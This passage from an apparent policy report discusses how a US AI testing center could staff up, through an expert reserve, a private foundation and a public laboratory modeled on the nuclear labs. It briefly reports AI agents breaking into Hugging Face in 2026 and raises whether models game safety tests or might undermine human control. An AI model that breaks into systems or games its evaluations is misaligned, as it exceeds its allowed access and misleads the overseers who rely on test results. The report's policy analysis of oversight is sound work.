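| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone qualified, including company staff | Temporary or occasional work; usually no more than the GS-15 daily rate | Cannot do work that regular employees already do |
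| Schedule A, a form of excepted service | Anyone qualified | Time limit depends on what OPM has approved; ordinary federal pay limits | No cost sharing |

Hiring by these routes routinely takes three to six months. According to the study, a Secret clearance takes several months, and the highest levels take six months to more than a year. An expert whom officials called at the start of a crisis might therefore arrive after it was over. Only citizens can get a clearance, which rules out many AI researchers working in America, and past drug use disqualifies or discourages others.

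The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve of AI experts who would get clearances and train together in advance. They would serve for short periods as "special government employees", with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. According to the study, this may be the only one of its six proposals that could meet the need by itself. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a similar Tech Force Reserve, starting with a $100 million program at the Pentagon. That reserve would mainly help the government adopt AI, so its members might work regularly instead of waiting for an emergency.

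Special government employees can serve for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. At the top base rate on NIST's 2026 pay sheet for experts and consultants, one would earn about $630 a day, or $82,000 for 130 days. Someone on the industry median of $500,000 earns about $1,900 per working day. US law allows special government employees to keep a private salary, so an AI company could make up the difference. That would solve the pay problem, but the expert would be working for the government while on an AI company's payroll.

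The conflict would be worst when the government most needed help. If officials had called up such a reserve in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the people who best understood those agents would have been OpenAI employees who probably owned shares in the company. Reservists from Anthropic or Google would have examined a competitor's private records and could have remembered what they learned when they went back to work. They might also have owned shares whose value depended on the investigation's outcome. METR investigated the agents' behavior and published its findings, which shows that an organization with its own staff can respond to an incident without borrowing anyone from a competitor.

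Selling the shares would remove part of the conflict, but few people would sell stock they expected to grow in value for a few weeks' service. Restrictions on former officials could also affect a reservist's private work long afterwards. And companies might refuse to release people, since a company caught up in a crisis would especially need its own experts.

A reserve could reduce these problems by addressing them in advance. Officials could record each member's employer and investments, decide which companies that person must not investigate, and recruit enough people to cover every likely case. University professors and former company researchers who had sold their shares would be especially useful. Limiting the reserve to such people would make it more independent, but fewer of its members would know how companies build their newest models.

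The institute also suggests cheaper measures. Agencies could list the AI experts they already employ, or pay contractors to keep specialists available at short notice. An agency could sign a contract with several firms and then order work from any of them quickly. Negotiating such a contract takes a long time, so it would have to be in place before a crisis.

This would do little for CAISSI's daily work. A hundred reservists each serving the full 130 days would provide as much time as 50 full-time employees, but most would serve far less, and each new arrival would have to learn how the center works.

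### A foundation for private money

Congress could also let private donors help. The EPIC Act, introduced in the previous Congress and again in the current one, would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies, charities and others could support NIST and its units, including CAISI. IFP expects it to fund large fellowship programs and industry partnerships that NIST would find hard to run by itself. Similar foundations already support the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Energy Department.

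A foundation could pay fellows more flexibly than the government pays its employees, and could organize a fellowship without waiting for the next budget. It would need little public money. But its supporters see it as an addition to CAISI's budget, not a replacement. IFP says Congress would still have to pay for the core work, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks a foundation could not provide large-scale technical capacity over many years. Donors can lose interest, and a researcher considering a move to Washington would want to know who would be paying their salary in three years.

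AI companies are among the richest potential donors. Anthropic's staff cost about $1.7 billion in a single quarter of 2026, or more than $18 million a day, which is nearly twice what Congress gives CAISI in a year. A gift that was trivial to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could therefore pay for half of the center's work.

A company could benefit from such a gift without asking for a favorable test result. It could offer money for research on Chinese models, or for standards that its products already met, and nothing for research on whether its own agents obey instructions. Each project might be worthwhile, but the center would gradually do more of the work its donors preferred. Fellows might also hope for a job with the company that paid for their fellowship.

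Charities have their own aims, and some donors to AI safety research made their fortunes in AI companies. A foundation could refuse money from any company whose models CAISI tests, and from that company's employees, as METR does. METR's published rule does not mention investors, who can also profit from a good test result. Pooling company money and letting NIST decide how to spend it would be a weaker safeguard, because the companies could still threaten to stop giving. Publishing every gift would help outsiders judge whether money had affected CAISI's choices, provided CAISI could also publish its work.

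### Whether the nuclear laboratories are a good model

The weapons laboratories show that the US government can get first-rate science from people it does not employ. Supporters of an AI laboratory could also point out that these laboratories began without experienced staff. In 1943 most of the physicists the Army needed worked at universities, and the government built Los Alamos around them within months. The proposed AI laboratory would likewise gather experts from elsewhere.

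The physicists recruited in 1943, however, did not have to give up company shares. The government has paid for the weapons laboratories' buildings, machines and research for more than 80 years, and it is the only legal customer for a warhead design in the United States. A weapons scientist who leaves Los Alamos can use general skills elsewhere but has to give up the specialty. An AI researcher could move from a public laboratory to any of several companies and do nearly the same work for much more money. The weapons laboratories' attrition of 5 to 12 percent a year is therefore a poor guide to what a public AI laboratory could expect.

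The companies also own the largest models and most of the computers that train them. A public laboratory could rent enough computing power to test a finished model but could not repeat the company's training to find out why the model behaves as it does. The companies' information about their models is harder to replace than the machines. IFP points out that companies keep much of what they know about frontier models secret because of competition, and that briefings for officials tend to be general and sanitized. When the NRC sends a safety question to Sandia, the NRC can withhold a reactor license until the company seeking it supplies the data. CAISI has no such power, so a laboratory working for it might employ excellent researchers and still see only what companies chose to show them. The EU AI Office can demand the information but has few people able to analyze it.

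Nuclear laboratories also benefit from agreed methods. Engineers can compare a computer model of a reactor accident with decades of experiments, and reviewers know which calculations a company should provide. By contrast, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI models might try to undermine human control. Companies report test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. A new AI laboratory would have to invent much of its science while officials were already relying on its results.

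AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. A nuclear laboratory can spend ten years on an experiment and expect the relevant reactors to still be running at the end. If METR's central estimate is right and the pace continues, AI would advance as much in the 18 months needed to set up a laboratory as it would have in about three years at the earlier rate. Tests designed for the models of early 2027 might be too easy by the time the laboratory opened.

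Much of the expertise needed to test models already exists outside the companies that build them. AISI and METR have found serious weaknesses in frontier models and in companies' safeguards without training such models. IFP also thinks that much of the research on backdoors and on resistance to attack could take place outside government. Industry already tests general abilities well, so a public laboratory could concentrate on questions that companies neglect or have reasons to avoid.

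The existing nuclear laboratories could help with one of those questions. Only someone who knows the right answers can judge whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, and the government cannot share that knowledge with an AI company's ordinary staff. The scarce expertise for this work is in weapons science, which the government already pays for. IFP expects CAISSI to develop tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers with agencies such as the Energy Department.

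An AI laboratory would also need the steady funding that the nuclear laboratories depend on. The rules for an FFRDC call for reasonable continuity of support, yet in 2026 CAISSI relied on a temporary loan for about a third of its budget. A researcher would have little reason to leave METR or a university for a laboratory that might lose a third of its money the following year. Commerce could make the offer more credible by asking Congress for several years of funding at the start and by letting the laboratory publish its results even when they embarrass an AI company or the White House.
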